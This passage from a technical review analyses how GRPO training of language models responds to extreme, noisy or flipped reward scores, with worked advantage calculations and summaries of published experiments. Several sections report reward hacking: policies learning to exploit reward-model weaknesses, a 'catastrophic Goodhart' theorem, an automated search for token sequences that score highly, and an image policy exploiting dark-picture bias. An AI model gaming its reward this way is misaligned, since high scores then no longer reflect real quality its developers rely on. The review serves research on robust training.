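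This experiment was designed to find weaknesses, so it shows that optimisation can inflate a tail but gives little evidence of how often ordinary training does so. The diagnostic is also weak evidence that the tail is heavy in the strict sense. A mixture of ordinary answers and a few exploits with very high scores would produce the same fast growth, even if the scores within each group had a light tail.

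Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, found a related pattern in the internal representations of a reward model they designed. Across four language models and 15 datasets, answers that exploited the reward model after reinforcement learning lay far from the cluster formed by the original model's answers. This result concerns distances between representations, so it doesn't measure how heavy the score tails are. It supports the idea that exploitation takes the policy into regions where earlier measurements of the grader no longer apply.

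The two sets of results are compatible, because a reward model can give light-tailed scores to an untrained policy's answers and much more extreme scores once a policy has learned the reward model's weaknesses. In the second case, training is partly responsible for the extreme scores. If a run deteriorates while its score tail grows, the tail may be a result of the policy exploiting the reward model, not the original cause of the deterioration.

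### The whole stream and the single group

A histogram of scores from a whole dataset combines differences between prompts with differences between answers to the same prompt. GRPO's usual advantage depends only on differences between answers to the same prompt. Suppose one prompt in 100 gets scores near 100 and all the others get scores near 0, with answers to the same prompt differing by at most 1. The pooled histogram has extreme values, but they aren't outliers within their group, because every score in that group is high. Reward models can produce this pattern because their zero point can differ between prompts. Normalising over a batch instead of a group would let these extreme values affect the advantages.

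Conversely, a score of 0.95 may be common across the whole dataset but still be an outlier in a group whose other seven scores are about 0.50. Tail tests on pooled scores cannot detect such outliers, and neither Li and colleagues nor Kwa and colleagues report how far scores lie from the others in their group.

Even when the score distribution has a heavy tail, most groups contain no extreme score. If scores followed a t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, roughly 3 per cent of groups of eight would contain a score more than five standard deviations from the mean.

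The rate at which exploitation produces outliers changes during training. Suppose an exploit always earns a very high score and answers are sampled in groups of eight. When 1 per cent of the policy's answers use the exploit, about 8 per cent of groups contain at least one such answer, nearly always alone among seven ordinary ones. At 50 per cent, almost every group contains both kinds, usually several of each, so there is no single outlier. At 99 per cent, the rare ordinary answer is the outlier, with a very low score. A tail measurement from one point in the run would describe only one of these stages.

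### KL penalties and heavy-tailed error

Kwa and colleagues measured tails because of a theorem about what happens when a policy maximises a flawed score. They write the score as U = V + X, where V is the true quality of an answer and X is the error. Training with a KL penalty aims to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[U] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where π is the policy, π₀ is the reference model and β sets the strength of the penalty. The hope is that a policy close to the reference model cannot exploit the error very much.

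If the scores of the reference model's answers are heavy-tailed, this hope fails. For any target score and any KL budget, however small, some policy exceeds the target within the budget. The proof builds one by choosing a high threshold t and raising the probability of scores above it to c/t, for a fixed number c. Because those scores exceed t, the average score rises by at least about c. The KL cost is approximately

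$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(X_0>t)}$$

where X₀ is a score under the reference model. With a heavy tail, −ln P(X₀ > t) grows more slowly than t, so the cost goes to zero as the threshold rises.

With c = 10, a tail that shrinks like 1/t³ and a threshold of 1,000, the policy reaches the extreme region in 1 per cent of its answers, and the KL divergence is about 0.15 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). At a threshold of one million, the divergence is about 0.0003 nats for a similar gain in average score. With an exponential tail, e^{−t}, the divergence is about 10 nats at a threshold of 1,000, and raising the threshold further does not reduce it. Kwa and colleagues prove that with any light-tailed score, the possible gain shrinks to zero as the allowed KL divergence does.

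If the error is heavy-tailed and true quality is light-tailed, such a policy can have a very high score yet be no better than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being reliable once people aim for it.

They also ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scores highly, to see whether a policy could raise its average score a lot while diverging little from Llama. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33 for Llama's text, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write it. A policy that produced it 1 per cent of the time would gain about 0.02 in average score and diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats. The search covered a tiny part of the possible inputs, so it does not rule out better exploits.

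Light tails do not guarantee safety either. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality can rise without limit as the penalty weakens, provided that error and quality are light-tailed and independent, and quality has no upper limit. Independence is the doubtful condition, and they give an example where it fails. Quality is normally distributed and the error averages zero at every level of quality, but only answers of middling quality have any error. Answers with extremely high scores are then no better on average than the whole population. They suggest that this kind of dependence explains why earlier experiments found true quality falling under optimisation even though reward models look light-tailed.

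The theorem concerns which policies score well on the objective, but GRPO's stability depends on the path that training takes. Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on training dynamics. They think the score and the KL divergence are more likely to grow together than training is to settle at a policy with almost no divergence. GRPO also normalises scores, so a lone score of one million gives almost the same advantage as a lone score of 1,000.

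The policy must also sample the extreme answers before it can make them more likely. In the example with a threshold of 1,000, the reference model produces one such answer in a billion, or about one every 120,000 rounds at 8,192 samples per round. A policy could reach these answers sooner by first learning to produce ones with moderately high scores, but the theorem does not establish whether gradient updates would lead it to do so.

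## What one extreme score does to a group's advantages

An exploit, a rare fault in a reward model or a software bug can put one extreme score into a group. GRPO computes advantages from the group's scores alone, so the cause of an extreme score doesn't affect the advantages. The effect of one extreme score therefore follows from algebra, whether or not the grader's scores have heavy tails.

In their multi-agent paper, Li and colleagues attribute oscillation and divergence to a fragile batch mean. They narrow this claim in their later dual-channel paper. A large error in one score wipes out the differences between the advantages of the other answers, but they prove that it cannot push any advantage beyond a fixed limit.

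### Adding Δ to one score

Take a group of G scores with mean m and standard deviation σ, and suppose that an error adds Δ to one of them, r_j. The total rises by Δ, so the mean rises by Δ/G. The variance becomes

$$\sigma_\Delta^2 = \sigma^2 + \frac{2\Delta(r_j - m)}{G} + \frac{G-1}{G^2}\,\Delta^2$$

The middle term depends on where the score started, so a small error that lifts a low score towards the mean can reduce the standard deviation. Once the error is large, the last term dominates and the standard deviation grows in proportion to |Δ|, approaching about a third of |Δ| in a group of eight.

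The outlier now lies roughly Δ(G−1)/G above the new mean, and every other answer lies roughly Δ/G below it. Both distances grow with Δ, but so does the standard deviation that divides them. As a positive Δ grows, the advantages settle at

$$A_j \to \sqrt{G-1}, \qquad A_i \to -\frac{1}{\sqrt{G-1}} \ \text{ for every other answer}$$

For a group of eight these limits are +2.65 and −0.38. If the error is negative, the signs swap.

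In a group of G answers, no advantage can exceed √(G−1), whatever the scores. The advantages sum to zero, and their squares sum to at most G. If one answer has advantage M, the other G−1 advantages must sum to −M. Their squares then sum to at least M²/(G−1), with the minimum reached when they are all equal. So M² + M²/(G−1) cannot exceed G, which gives M ≤ √(G−1).

The difference in advantage between two correctly scored answers is (r_i − r_k)/σ_Δ. The error increases σ_Δ but doesn't change r_i − r_k, so the difference shrinks towards zero. The remaining differences are called the *clean contrast*, which Li and colleagues measure as the root-mean-square difference in advantage over all pairs of correctly scored answers.

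### Eight scores, one of them wrong

If the grader gives the worst answer in the earlier example a score of 10.1 instead of 0.1, the mean rises from 0.5 to 1.75 and the standard deviation from 0.274 to 3.16.

| Correct score | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 (scored 10.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage without the error | +1.46 | +1.10 | +0.73 | +0.37 | −0.37 | −0.73 | −1.10 | −1.46 |
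| Advantage with the error | −0.27 | −0.30 | −0.33 | −0.36 | −0.43 | −0.46 | −0.49 | +2.64 |
| With the error, no division by the standard deviation | −0.85 | −0.95 | −1.05 | −1.15 | −1.35 | −1.45 | −1.55 | +8.35 |

The worst answer now has the largest weight in the group, and that weight is positive when it should be negative. The best answer's term in the update lowers that answer's probability instead of raising it. The seven correctly scored answers are still in the right order, but the gap between the best and worst of them has fallen from 2.56 to 0.22.

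The squared advantages always sum to eight, so we can compare how that total is divided with and without the scoring error. Without the error, differences among the seven correctly scored answers account for about 70 per cent of the total. With it, the outlier accounts for 87 per cent, the downward push shared by the other seven for 12 per cent, and the differences among those seven for about half of one per cent.

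Smaller errors do different damage:

| Score given to the worst answer | Mean | Standard deviation | Its advantage | Advantage of the best answer | Gap between best and worst of the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.50 | 0.27 | −1.46 | +1.46 | 2.56 |
| 1.1 | 0.63 | 0.29 | +1.64 | +0.95 | 2.41 |
| 3.3 | 0.90 | 0.94 | +2.57 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| 10.1 | 1.75 | 3.16 | +2.64 | −0.27 | 0.22 |
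| 100.1 | 13.0 | 32.9 | +2.65 | −0.37 | 0.02 |

By 3.3, the outlier's advantage is nearly at its maximum. A larger error hardly changes the outlier's weight, but it further shrinks the differences between the other answers' advantages, leaving less signal about which of those answers are better.

As Δ grows, advantages change sign before contrast disappears. An answer above the mean gets a negative advantage once Δ exceeds G times its original lead. The answer with 0.6 leads by 0.1, so its advantage turns negative when Δ passes 0.8. At that point the wrong score is only 0.9, which is ordinary for this group, so no outlier detector would flag it.

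The sign of an answer's advantage can reverse even without a grading error. Kim (2026), in *MC-GRPO*, took 128 answers to each of 250 prompts and treated the sign of each answer's advantage in that large pool as correct. In random subsets of two, four or eight answers, some answers had the opposite sign, most often in subsets of two and four, for all three pairs of model and dataset. One high score in a small subset can raise the mean above the scores of answers that are above average in the full pool. This requires scores between 0 and 1, such as the 0.5 in Kim's illustration. With a 0/1 verifier, an accepted answer can never score below the mean, so a grading error reverses only the misgraded answer's sign.

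A score that is far too low has the opposite effect. If the grader gives the best answer −9.1 instead of 0.9, that answer's advantage is −2.64 and the other seven answers' advantages range from +0.27 to +0.49. The update therefore makes even the worst answer, correctly scored at 0.1, more likely.

When advantages are normalised within each group, one extreme score distorts only its own group's advantages. In a batch of 64 groups, that group still has one sixty-fourth of the total squared weight, as it would with correct scores. The extreme score therefore replaces the signal from one prompt with a misdirected contribution of normal size, and does not cause an explosive update.

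### Why a more robust centre does not solve it

Li and colleagues prove that no choice of centre and shared scale fully protects a group's advantages from an outlier. The outlier pulls the mean upwards, but replacing the mean with a centre that the outlier cannot move, such as the median, does not solve the problem if every answer's distance from that centre is divided by the same scale. If the scale stays fixed as the error grows, the outlier's advantage grows without limit. If the scale grows fast enough to limit the outlier's advantage, every other answer's advantage goes to zero.

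With the error, the median of the eight scores is 0.65. Subtracting it and dividing by the root-mean-square distance from the median, which is 3.35, gives the outlier an advantage of +2.82 and the best answer +0.07. The best answer's advantage is positive again, but the gap in advantage between the best and worst correctly scored answers is 0.21, slightly smaller than with the mean.

The alternative is to make the scale robust as well. Kim divides by the median absolute deviation, the median distance from the median, which is 0.25 here. The advantages of the correctly scored answers then range from −1.8 to +1.0, which separates them well, but the outlier's advantage is +37.8. Keeping that separation without giving the outlier such a large advantage requires a further step, such as capping how far any score can lie from the centre before computing the scale.

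### Without division by the standard deviation

Dr. GRPO subtracts the mean without dividing by the standard deviation, so nothing limits the outlier's advantage. In the example that advantage is +8.35, and with a score of 100.1 it would be +87.1. The advantages of the best and worst of the other answers remain 0.7 apart, as before the error.

Within one group, the GRPO and Dr. GRPO advantages are proportional, so Dr. GRPO preserves the clean contrast no better than GRPO relative to the outlier. Each Dr. GRPO value is 3.16 times the GRPO value, but the outlier has 87 per cent of the squared weight under both methods, and the group's gradient points in the same direction.

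GRPO divides by the standard deviation, so when the optimiser adds up the groups in a batch, a corrupted group counts as much as any other and the damage is confined to one prompt. Dr. GRPO leaves out this division, so one bad score can overwhelm the signal from the rest of the batch. The corrupted group counts 11.6 times as much as a group with the eight correct scores, and 120 times as much if the bad score is 100.1.

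How far the policy then moves depends on the optimiser. Most GRPO training uses AdamW, which divides a running average of past gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares. *On the Hidden Objective Biases of Group-based Reinforcement Learning* (Fontana, Simoni and colleagues, 2026) proves that multiplying every score by the same factor leaves AdamW's updates unchanged, provided there is no KL penalty and the optimiser's stability constant is negligible. This result doesn't extend to a single spike, which is much larger than the other gradients in the running averages.

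Without division by the group's standard deviation, the gradient can grow without limit, but AdamW or a cap on the gradient's size restricts how far the weights move. With AdamW's usual decay rates of 0.9 and 0.999, a gradient far larger than all earlier ones moves a weight by about 3.2 times the learning rate on that step, however large the gradient is. Momentum carries the push into the following steps, and Fontana and colleagues show that this continues even after PPO-style clipping has cut the gradient to zero. The squared gradient also stays in AdamW's slower running average, which shrinks later updates for hundreds of steps.

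Leaving out the division also makes random errors easier to average out. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (Bereket and Leskovec, 2025) shows that if we only subtract the group mean, an answer's expected advantage is (G−1)/G times its true advantage, where G is the group size, so random errors that average zero cancel over enough groups. Dividing by the standard deviation adds a bias that depends on the policy, because an extreme score raises the standard deviation it is divided by.

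Some models are trained to predict the probability of a yes-or-no event, and their reward is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. Suppose the true probability of "yes" is 80 per cent, seven answers in a group predict 80 per cent, and one predicts 99. The overconfident answer scores −0.01 against the others' −0.22 if the outcome is "yes", and −4.61 against their −1.61 if it is "no". Its average score is lower than theirs, so subtracting the group's mean reward, without dividing by the standard deviation, gives it an expected advantage of −0.38.

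Dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the size of the gap. One answer whose score differs from seven identical scores always gets an advantage of ±2.65, so the overconfident answer gets +2.65 four times out of five and −2.65 once. Its expected advantage is +1.59, and GRPO reinforces the worse prediction. The score of −4.61 is extreme but correct, and it provides the most important information for training the policy. A method that neutralises all extreme scores will therefore lose some real signal.

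### A single false positive

A 0/1 verifier can produce the limiting case with an error of just 1. The +2.65 that a lone accepted answer gets in a group of eight is exactly √7, the ceiling for a group of that size. Wang, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO*, give the general formula. With n⁺ accepted and n⁻ rejected answers,

$$A^{+} = \sqrt{n^{-}/n^{+}}, \qquad A^{-} = -\sqrt{n^{+}/n^{-}}$$

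In a group of 16, a lone accepted answer gets √15, or +3.87.

If all eight answers are wrong and the verifier grades them correctly, the group has no effect on training. If the verifier accepts one of them by mistake, the group gets full weight, and *DAPO*'s filter for groups with uniform rewards does not remove it. The same mistake matters less on a question of medium difficulty. If four of eight answers are right and the verifier also accepts one wrong answer, each accepted answer gets an advantage of +0.77.

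A false positive is most likely to be the only accepted answer in its group, and so to have the greatest weight, on the hardest questions. Suppose a grader accepts every right answer and 2 per cent of wrong ones, the rate that El Mansouri and colleagues estimated for the strictest reward model in their audit. If the policy never answers a question correctly, about one in seven groups of eight answers will contain exactly one false positive. If it answers correctly 1 per cent of the time, two thirds of accepted answers are false positives. At 10 per cent correct, the share falls to 15 per cent.

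A lone accepted answer, if right, may be the policy's only success on a hard problem. Wang and colleagues accept that giving it a large weight helps when it comes from good reasoning that the policy rarely produces. But the formula gives a wrongly accepted answer the same weight, because it depends only on how many answers were accepted and rejected.

A lucky guess also earns the same reward as a reasoned solution, even when the verifier marks the final answer correctly. On a question with four options, random guessing produces four correct answers out of 16 on average. If the policy solves the question by reasoning 10 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses, fewer than a third of its correct answers come from reasoning.

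Guessing can also succeed outside multiple choice. Wang and colleagues sorted the answers in a training set of about 7,400 mathematics problems by form, and found that 56 per cent belonged to categories with a limited number of possible answers, such as integers between −10 and 10. A uniform random guess among those integers is right 4.8 per cent of the time. At that rate, 37 per cent of groups of 16 pure guesses would contain exactly one correct answer, which would receive an advantage of +3.87. Most of the other categories are much harder to guess, and for integers between −100 and 100 the rate is 0.5 per cent.

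A lone false negative has the opposite effect. If all eight answers are right and the checker rejects one, that answer gets an advantage of −2.65 and the others get +0.38 each. Rule-based checkers mostly make this kind of error, so their most heavily weighted errors occur on questions the policy already answers reliably. Each one trains the policy to avoid a correct answer, perhaps only because of its format.

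An isolated false positive pushes the policy towards one wrong answer, and the next may push it elsewhere. But if the verifier keeps accepting the same kind of wrong answer, the pushes add up. Gupta and Joshi cite an idealised analysis in which GRPO raises the probability of success above the reference policy's, and they note that this result holds for any binary reward, including a mistaken one.

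### Nearly tied groups

Dividing by the standard deviation also causes trouble when no score is extreme. Suppose a reward model gives four answers the scores 2.300, 2.304, 2.298 and 2.302. The mean is 2.301 and the standard deviation is 0.0022, so the advantages are −0.45, +1.34, −1.34 and +0.45. If the model's scores are reliable only to a few thousandths, these advantages are noise, yet the group has as much weight as one with large, real differences. The constant that implementations add to the denominator is too small to help. A common setting is one millionth, which changes these advantages by less than 0.05%.

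In *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) model each score as the answer's true value plus noise with variance τ². The group's variance is then about Var(f) + τ², where Var(f) is the variance of the true values. GRPO rescales this total to 1 for every prompt, so noise contributes τ²/(Var(f) + τ²) of the variance in advantages. With a noise standard deviation of 0.003, that share is about 0.1 per cent if the true values have a standard deviation of 0.1, and 90 per cent if theirs is 0.001. They conclude that normalisation helps when scores are reliable and hurts when they are noisy and tightly clustered.

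*RAGEN-2* (2026), a paper on training language-model agents, proves a lower limit on the squared error in GRPO's gradient estimate for a prompt. This limit is inversely proportional to the variance of the prompt's rewards. If two prompts are otherwise alike but the rewards for one have a tenth of the standard deviation, its limit is 100 times as high.

In image generation, reward models often give nearly identical scores to similar images from one prompt, and normalisation magnifies the differences. *Pref-GRPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls the result an "illusory advantage". It argues that the policy then learns to exploit the reward model's small biases, such as higher scores for unnaturally dark pictures, while scores rise and quality falls.

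In a nearly tied group, the centred scores shrink along with σ. This weakens their inference that the gradient grows as σ shrinks, which they draw from writing it as 1/σ times a term containing those scores. The advantages are large relative to the gaps between scores, but not relative to the advantages in other groups. A nearly tied group therefore gets normal weight, which its small score gaps do not justify. The harm depends on how many groups are nearly tied and on whether the noise favours something the policy can learn.

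Rewards that average many votes can be nearly tied even when every vote is accurate. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) trains recommendation models in which a suggestion's reward can be the share of people who named it. If one suggestion in a group gets one vote out of 40 and the rest get none, per-group scaling magnifies that vote 40-fold, giving the suggestion the same advantage as if all 40 people had named it. By contrast, with 0/1 rewards and groups of eight, the standard deviation of a mixed group is between 0.33 and 0.5, so the scaling varies by a factor of at most 1.51. The paper describes the 40-fold case as a worst case, not a typical outcome.

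When scores are nearly tied, even a small error can also make one of them dominate the group. If an error of 0.05 raises the fourth score in the example from 2.302 to 2.352, that score's advantage becomes 1.72, just short of the ceiling of 1.73 for a group of four.

### Pools larger than a group

The ceiling of √(G−1) for G scores becomes √(n−1) for a pool of n scores, rising from 2.6 for eight scores to 14.1 for 200. The squares of the advantages sum to n, so a single score can have a larger advantage in a larger pool. (With the G − 1 version of the standard deviation, the ceiling is (n−1)/√n, or 2.5 and 14.1.)

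An extreme score distorts the other advantages less in a larger pool. Suppose 200 scores have the same mean and spread as the original eight, and an error adds 10 to one that was exactly average. The mean rises by only 0.05, and the standard deviation increases 2.8-fold, compared with 11.6-fold in the group of eight. The advantage of an answer that scored 0.9 falls from +1.46 to +0.46 but stays positive. The outlier's advantage is +13.1. In a larger pool, the error therefore affects many more answers, though each less severely, and the outlier has far more influence.

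Pools of this size can arise unintentionally. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*, Wang (2026) trained agents on multi-step household tasks in groups of four attempts. The software treated every step as a separate sample and normalised across all steps of all four attempts, so a pool held up to about 200 scores. A pool of four would limit advantages to 1.5 with the version of the standard deviation that Wang uses. Wang measured advantages of 5 to 9, which are possible only with the larger pool.

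Those advantages came from a small bonus for predicting what the agent would observe next. When all four attempts failed, they received the same task reward, so the bonus supplied most of the remaining variation. Dividing by the standard deviation then cancelled the bonus's coefficient, so reducing it from 0.1 to 0.01 left the peak advantages at about 7. Without that division, they stayed near 0.1. The runs that kept both the bonus and the division eventually collapsed. Because the rewards were nearly tied and the pool was large, a bonus meant to be minor produced advantages several times larger than are possible in a group of four.

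The version of GRPO in *DeepSeekMath* that scores each reasoning step is similarly vulnerable to extreme scores. With eight answers of ten steps each, 80 scores are normalised together, and a single normalised score can be at most 8.9. A score on an answer's last step counts towards the advantage of every token in that answer, so one extreme score there can raise each token's advantage by as much as 8.9.

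### A test on saved scores

Li and colleagues examined the algebra's effect on real reward-model scores by altering scores saved from a training run. The policy was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the grader was InternLM2-1.8B-Reward. From 16,704 complete groups of 16 answers, they selected 5,000 at even intervals. They shifted one score at a time, up or down, by 0.5 to 16 times the standard deviation of the whole stream of scores, and recomputed the advantages.

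| Shift, in standard deviations of all scores | Increase in the group's standard deviation | Clean contrast that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6.9-fold | 14.5% |
| 16 | 27.4-fold | 3.6% |

At the largest shift, the advantages of the 15 unaltered answers changed by a root mean square of 0.98, about as much as if they had all been set to zero. Replacing the mean with an outlier-resistant centre barely changed the loss of contrast, as expected from the proof.

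The two columns of results contain the same information. Differences in advantage between unaltered answers are all divided by the group's standard deviation, so when the extreme score increases the standard deviation, those differences shrink by the same factor.

These shifts are severe relative to the usual spread within a group. The standard deviation of all saved scores was 1.165, but the typical standard deviation within a group was about 0.165, a seventh as large, because most of the variation was between prompts. A shift of four global standard deviations therefore equals about 28 typical within-group standard deviations, and a shift of 16 equals about 113. Kwa and colleagues found nothing this extreme in the reward-model scores of ordinary generated text.

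With a within-group standard deviation of 0.165, the variance formula predicts increases of 6.9-fold and 27.4-fold, almost exactly matching both results. Since the formula needed little confirmation, the experiment's most useful new finding is how tightly this reward model's scores cluster within a group.

With that figure, the formula implies that a milder error of one global standard deviation, or seven within-group ones, would remove about half of the clean contrast in a group of 16. In a group of eight, an error of about five within-group standard deviations would have the same effect. Even the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom produces such a score in only about 3 per cent of groups, so most prompts in a batch would keep their signal.

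Li and colleagues chose the size of the shifts and put one in every group they tested, so the results do not show how often a grader makes such errors. They also did not retrain a policy on the altered scores, and only training with corrupted rewards can show how much contrast a run can lose before its accuracy falls.

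## Training experiments with randomly flipped grades

Adding grading errors on purpose is the most direct way to learn how they affect training. Experimenters start with an accurate verifier, flip some of its 0/1 verdicts at random during training, and then test the policy with the unflipped verdicts. A matching run without flips shows what the policy would have learned from correct grades. Flipped grades can be noisy and biased but not heavy-tailed, so these runs measure how much harm noise does without extreme scores. Experiments with heavy-tailed noise need that measurement for comparison.

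### How flips weaken the training signal

With random flips the average score is μ = ρ⁺ + Jp, where p is the share of right answers, ρ⁺ and ρ⁻ are the false-positive and false-negative rates, and J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻. A right answer scores 1 − ρ⁻ on average and a wrong one ρ⁺, so subtracting μ gives

$$\text{right: } (1-\rho^-)-\mu = J(1-p), \qquad \text{wrong: } \rho^+-\mu = -Jp$$

With correct grades, the same two quantities are 1 − p and −p. Flips therefore multiply both the expected mean-centred score of every answer and the expected Dr. GRPO update by J. If both error rates equal f, then J = 1 − 2f, so flipping 10 per cent of grades leaves 80 per cent of the expected update, and flipping 40 per cent leaves 20 per cent.

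The noise in the update does not shrink with J, because each score still switches between 0 and 1. When J is 0.2, the signal is a fifth of its normal size but the noise is about the same, so it takes roughly 25 times as many groups (1/J²) to average out the noise and make the signal equally clear.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the grades, which flips can change. El Mansouri and colleagues show that flips therefore multiply its expected update by Jσ/σ̃, where σ = √(p(1−p)) is the standard deviation of correct grades and σ̃ = √(μ(1−μ)) is that of the flipped ones. With 10 per cent false positives and 20 per cent false negatives, J is 0.7. If the policy gets half its answers right, the two standard deviations are almost equal and the factor is about 0.70. If it gets 5 per cent right, flips raise the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.34, and the factor drops to 0.45. The formula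 assumes a very large group; for groups of eight, the same calculation gives about 0.63 instead of 0.45.

### Slower learning, drift or collapse

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this factor into a prediction about whole training runs. They follow b, the share of wrong answers that the policy gives to one question. In the simplest version, with one kind of right answer and one kind of wrong answer, GRPO changes it at the rate

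$$\frac{db}{dt} = -\eta\,\frac{J}{\tilde\sigma}\,b^2(1-b)^2$$

where η is the learning rate. Apart from J, every factor is positive, so the sign of J alone sets the direction. Above zero, wrong answers die out. At zero, the policy drifts with no preferred direction. Below zero, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues summarise the first case as "rate, not fate": noise delays the policy but does not change where it ends up.

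The equation describes an average over very large groups and small steps. It assumes that grading errors do not depend on what an answer contains and that the policy produces some right answers at the start. Under these conditions, ratio clipping has no effect to first order, but a KL penalty stops the policy before it reaches perfect accuracy, at a point that depends on J.

Even without a penalty, a verifier that sometimes rejects right answers slows training by more than a constant factor. Rad and colleagues show that b, the share of wrong answers, eventually falls like 1/t with such a verifier, compared with 1/t² if the verifier never rejects a right answer. In that late phase, reaching 0.1 per cent wrong answers takes about ten times as long in total as reaching 1 per cent, instead of about three times.

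They tested the prediction by training Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, on 10,239 Python problems, with unit tests as the accurate verifier. They used standard GRPO with groups of eight answers, ratio clipping and no KL penalty, and flipped each answer's grade independently. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps per run. Before training, the model solved about 12.8 per cent of 594 validation problems at the first attempt.

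| J | False positives | False negatives | Problems solved | Change from untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The effects are in the predicted directions. The runs provide weaker evidence about "fate", because the noisy ones finished well short of the clean one and nobody trained them long enough to see whether they would catch up.

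The fall at J = −0.1 is also far larger than the equation predicts. The wrong-way signal there is at most about a tenth as strong as the clean signal. If training with correct grades gained 8 points, one would expect a loss of around one point in the same time, but the policy lost nearly all its accuracy. Rad and colleagues suggest that longer answers from a deteriorating policy may have contributed. The software gave zero to any answer that hit the length limit, which would add false negatives and push J further down.

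At J = 0.3, false positives harmed training more than false negatives did. The late-time rates that Rad and colleagues cite to support this result favour a verifier without false negatives, which was the setting that did worse. Dividing by the standard deviation explains the result better. When the policy solves few problems, a verifier that accepts 70 per cent of wrong answers produces widely spread scores, so the division shrinks the signal more than it does with a verifier that rejects most right answers and gives nearly all zeros. For a question with a 12.8 per cent success rate and groups of eight, the expected signal is about 27 per cent of its clean size with only false positives and about 33 per cent with only false negatives.

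On this account, which kind of error does more harm depends on the difficulty of the problems. At a success rate of one half, false positives and false negatives do equal harm, and above that false negatives do more. Gupta and Joshi use Rad and colleagues' result as a reason to prefer rule-based checkers, which mostly err by rejecting correct answers. But the random-flip evidence for that preference comes from one model on problems it usually failed.

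### Larger losses and a run that failed to learn

El Mansouri and colleagues developed a correction for noisy grades, and their uncorrected baseline runs show much larger drops in accuracy. They flipped each answer's grade independently at five pairs of error rates, always with more false negatives than false positives. The table gives final accuracy, in per cent, for Dr. GRPO on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems.

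| Policy | Test | Correct grades | J = 0.8 | J = 0.7 | J = 0.5 | J = 0.3 | J = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | GSM8K | 74.3 | 71.1 | 69.4 | 65.9 | 62.2 | 48.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | GSM8K | 65.7 | 60.1 | 59.8 | 53.0 | 50.2 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | MATH | 48.9 | – | 39.7 | – | 34.2 | – |
| Llama-3.2-3B | MATH | 52.8 | – | 51.0 | – | 52.6 | – |
| Qwen3-4B | MATH | 52.2 | – | 39.5 | – | 24.9 | – |

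The losses range from 0.2 to 30.7 points. In the one comparable run with standard GRPO, on Qwen3-0.6B with 20 per cent false positives and 10 per cent false negatives, the GSM8K score fell from 78.4 to 75.7 per cent.

Each figure comes from a single seed, with groups of five, ten passes through the data, a KL penalty of 0.01 and no ratio clipping. Llama-3.2-3B scored higher at J = 0.3 than at J = 0.7, so chance can move a result by at least a point or two. El Mansouri and colleagues do not give the scores before training, so readers cannot tell whether a policy learned little or got worse. Qwen3-4B probably got worse, since it finished below the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B at the same noise level.

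Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting*, report a more severe failure. They trained on mathematics problems with standard GRPO and with S-GRPO, their variant that gives less weight to lopsided groups. With 10 per cent of grades flipped (J = 0.8), standard GRPO learned slowly. They write that its performance "collapses entirely" with 20 per cent flipped (J = 0.6), meaning that accuracy did not meaningfully improve within 100 steps. They show training curves for these runs but do not name the model or give final scores.

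Shen and colleagues attribute the halt in learning to groups with few successes, where a single false positive can receive the largest advantage. They calculate that one such error distorts a group with one accepted answer in eight up to 60 per cent more than it distorts an evenly split group, although their formulas give about 50 per cent. This imbalance does not explain why learning stopped. Rad and colleagues also used standard GRPO with groups of eight, on problems that the policy usually failed, so lopsided groups must have been common. Their policy still gained 5.8 points at J = 0.7 and improved even at J = 0.3.

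### Flipping a whole group or a single answer

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, report the mildest effect. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on 57,000 mathematics problems and flipped grades by question, so that all four answers to an affected question received the wrong grade. With 40 per cent of questions flipped, the policy's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from about 5 per cent to a peak of 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent with correct grades. At 50 per cent, where the grades carry no information, the policy failed to learn.

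This is indirect evidence about GRPO, because Lv and colleagues used PPO with a value network, and whole-question flips affect the two methods differently. Suppose the policy always gets a question right and 40 per cent of questions are flipped. A well-trained value network predicts 0.6, so every answer gets an advantage of −0.6 when the question is flipped and +0.4 when it is not. In GRPO, the four answers would have equal scores in both cases, so there would be no update.

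*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compares different kinds of flip under GRPO. The experiments used MBPP, a set of basic Python problems with three unit tests each, and scored each answer by the share of tests it passed, with a small penalty for bad formatting. All the noisy runs below flipped 10 per cent of test results and differed only in which results flipped together. The scores given below are validation rewards under correct grading.

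| What flips together | Qwen3-8B, best | Qwen3-8B, final | GLM4-9B, best | GLM4-9B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (correct grades) | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| All tests for all answers in the group | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| One test for all answers in the group | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.891 | 0.869 |
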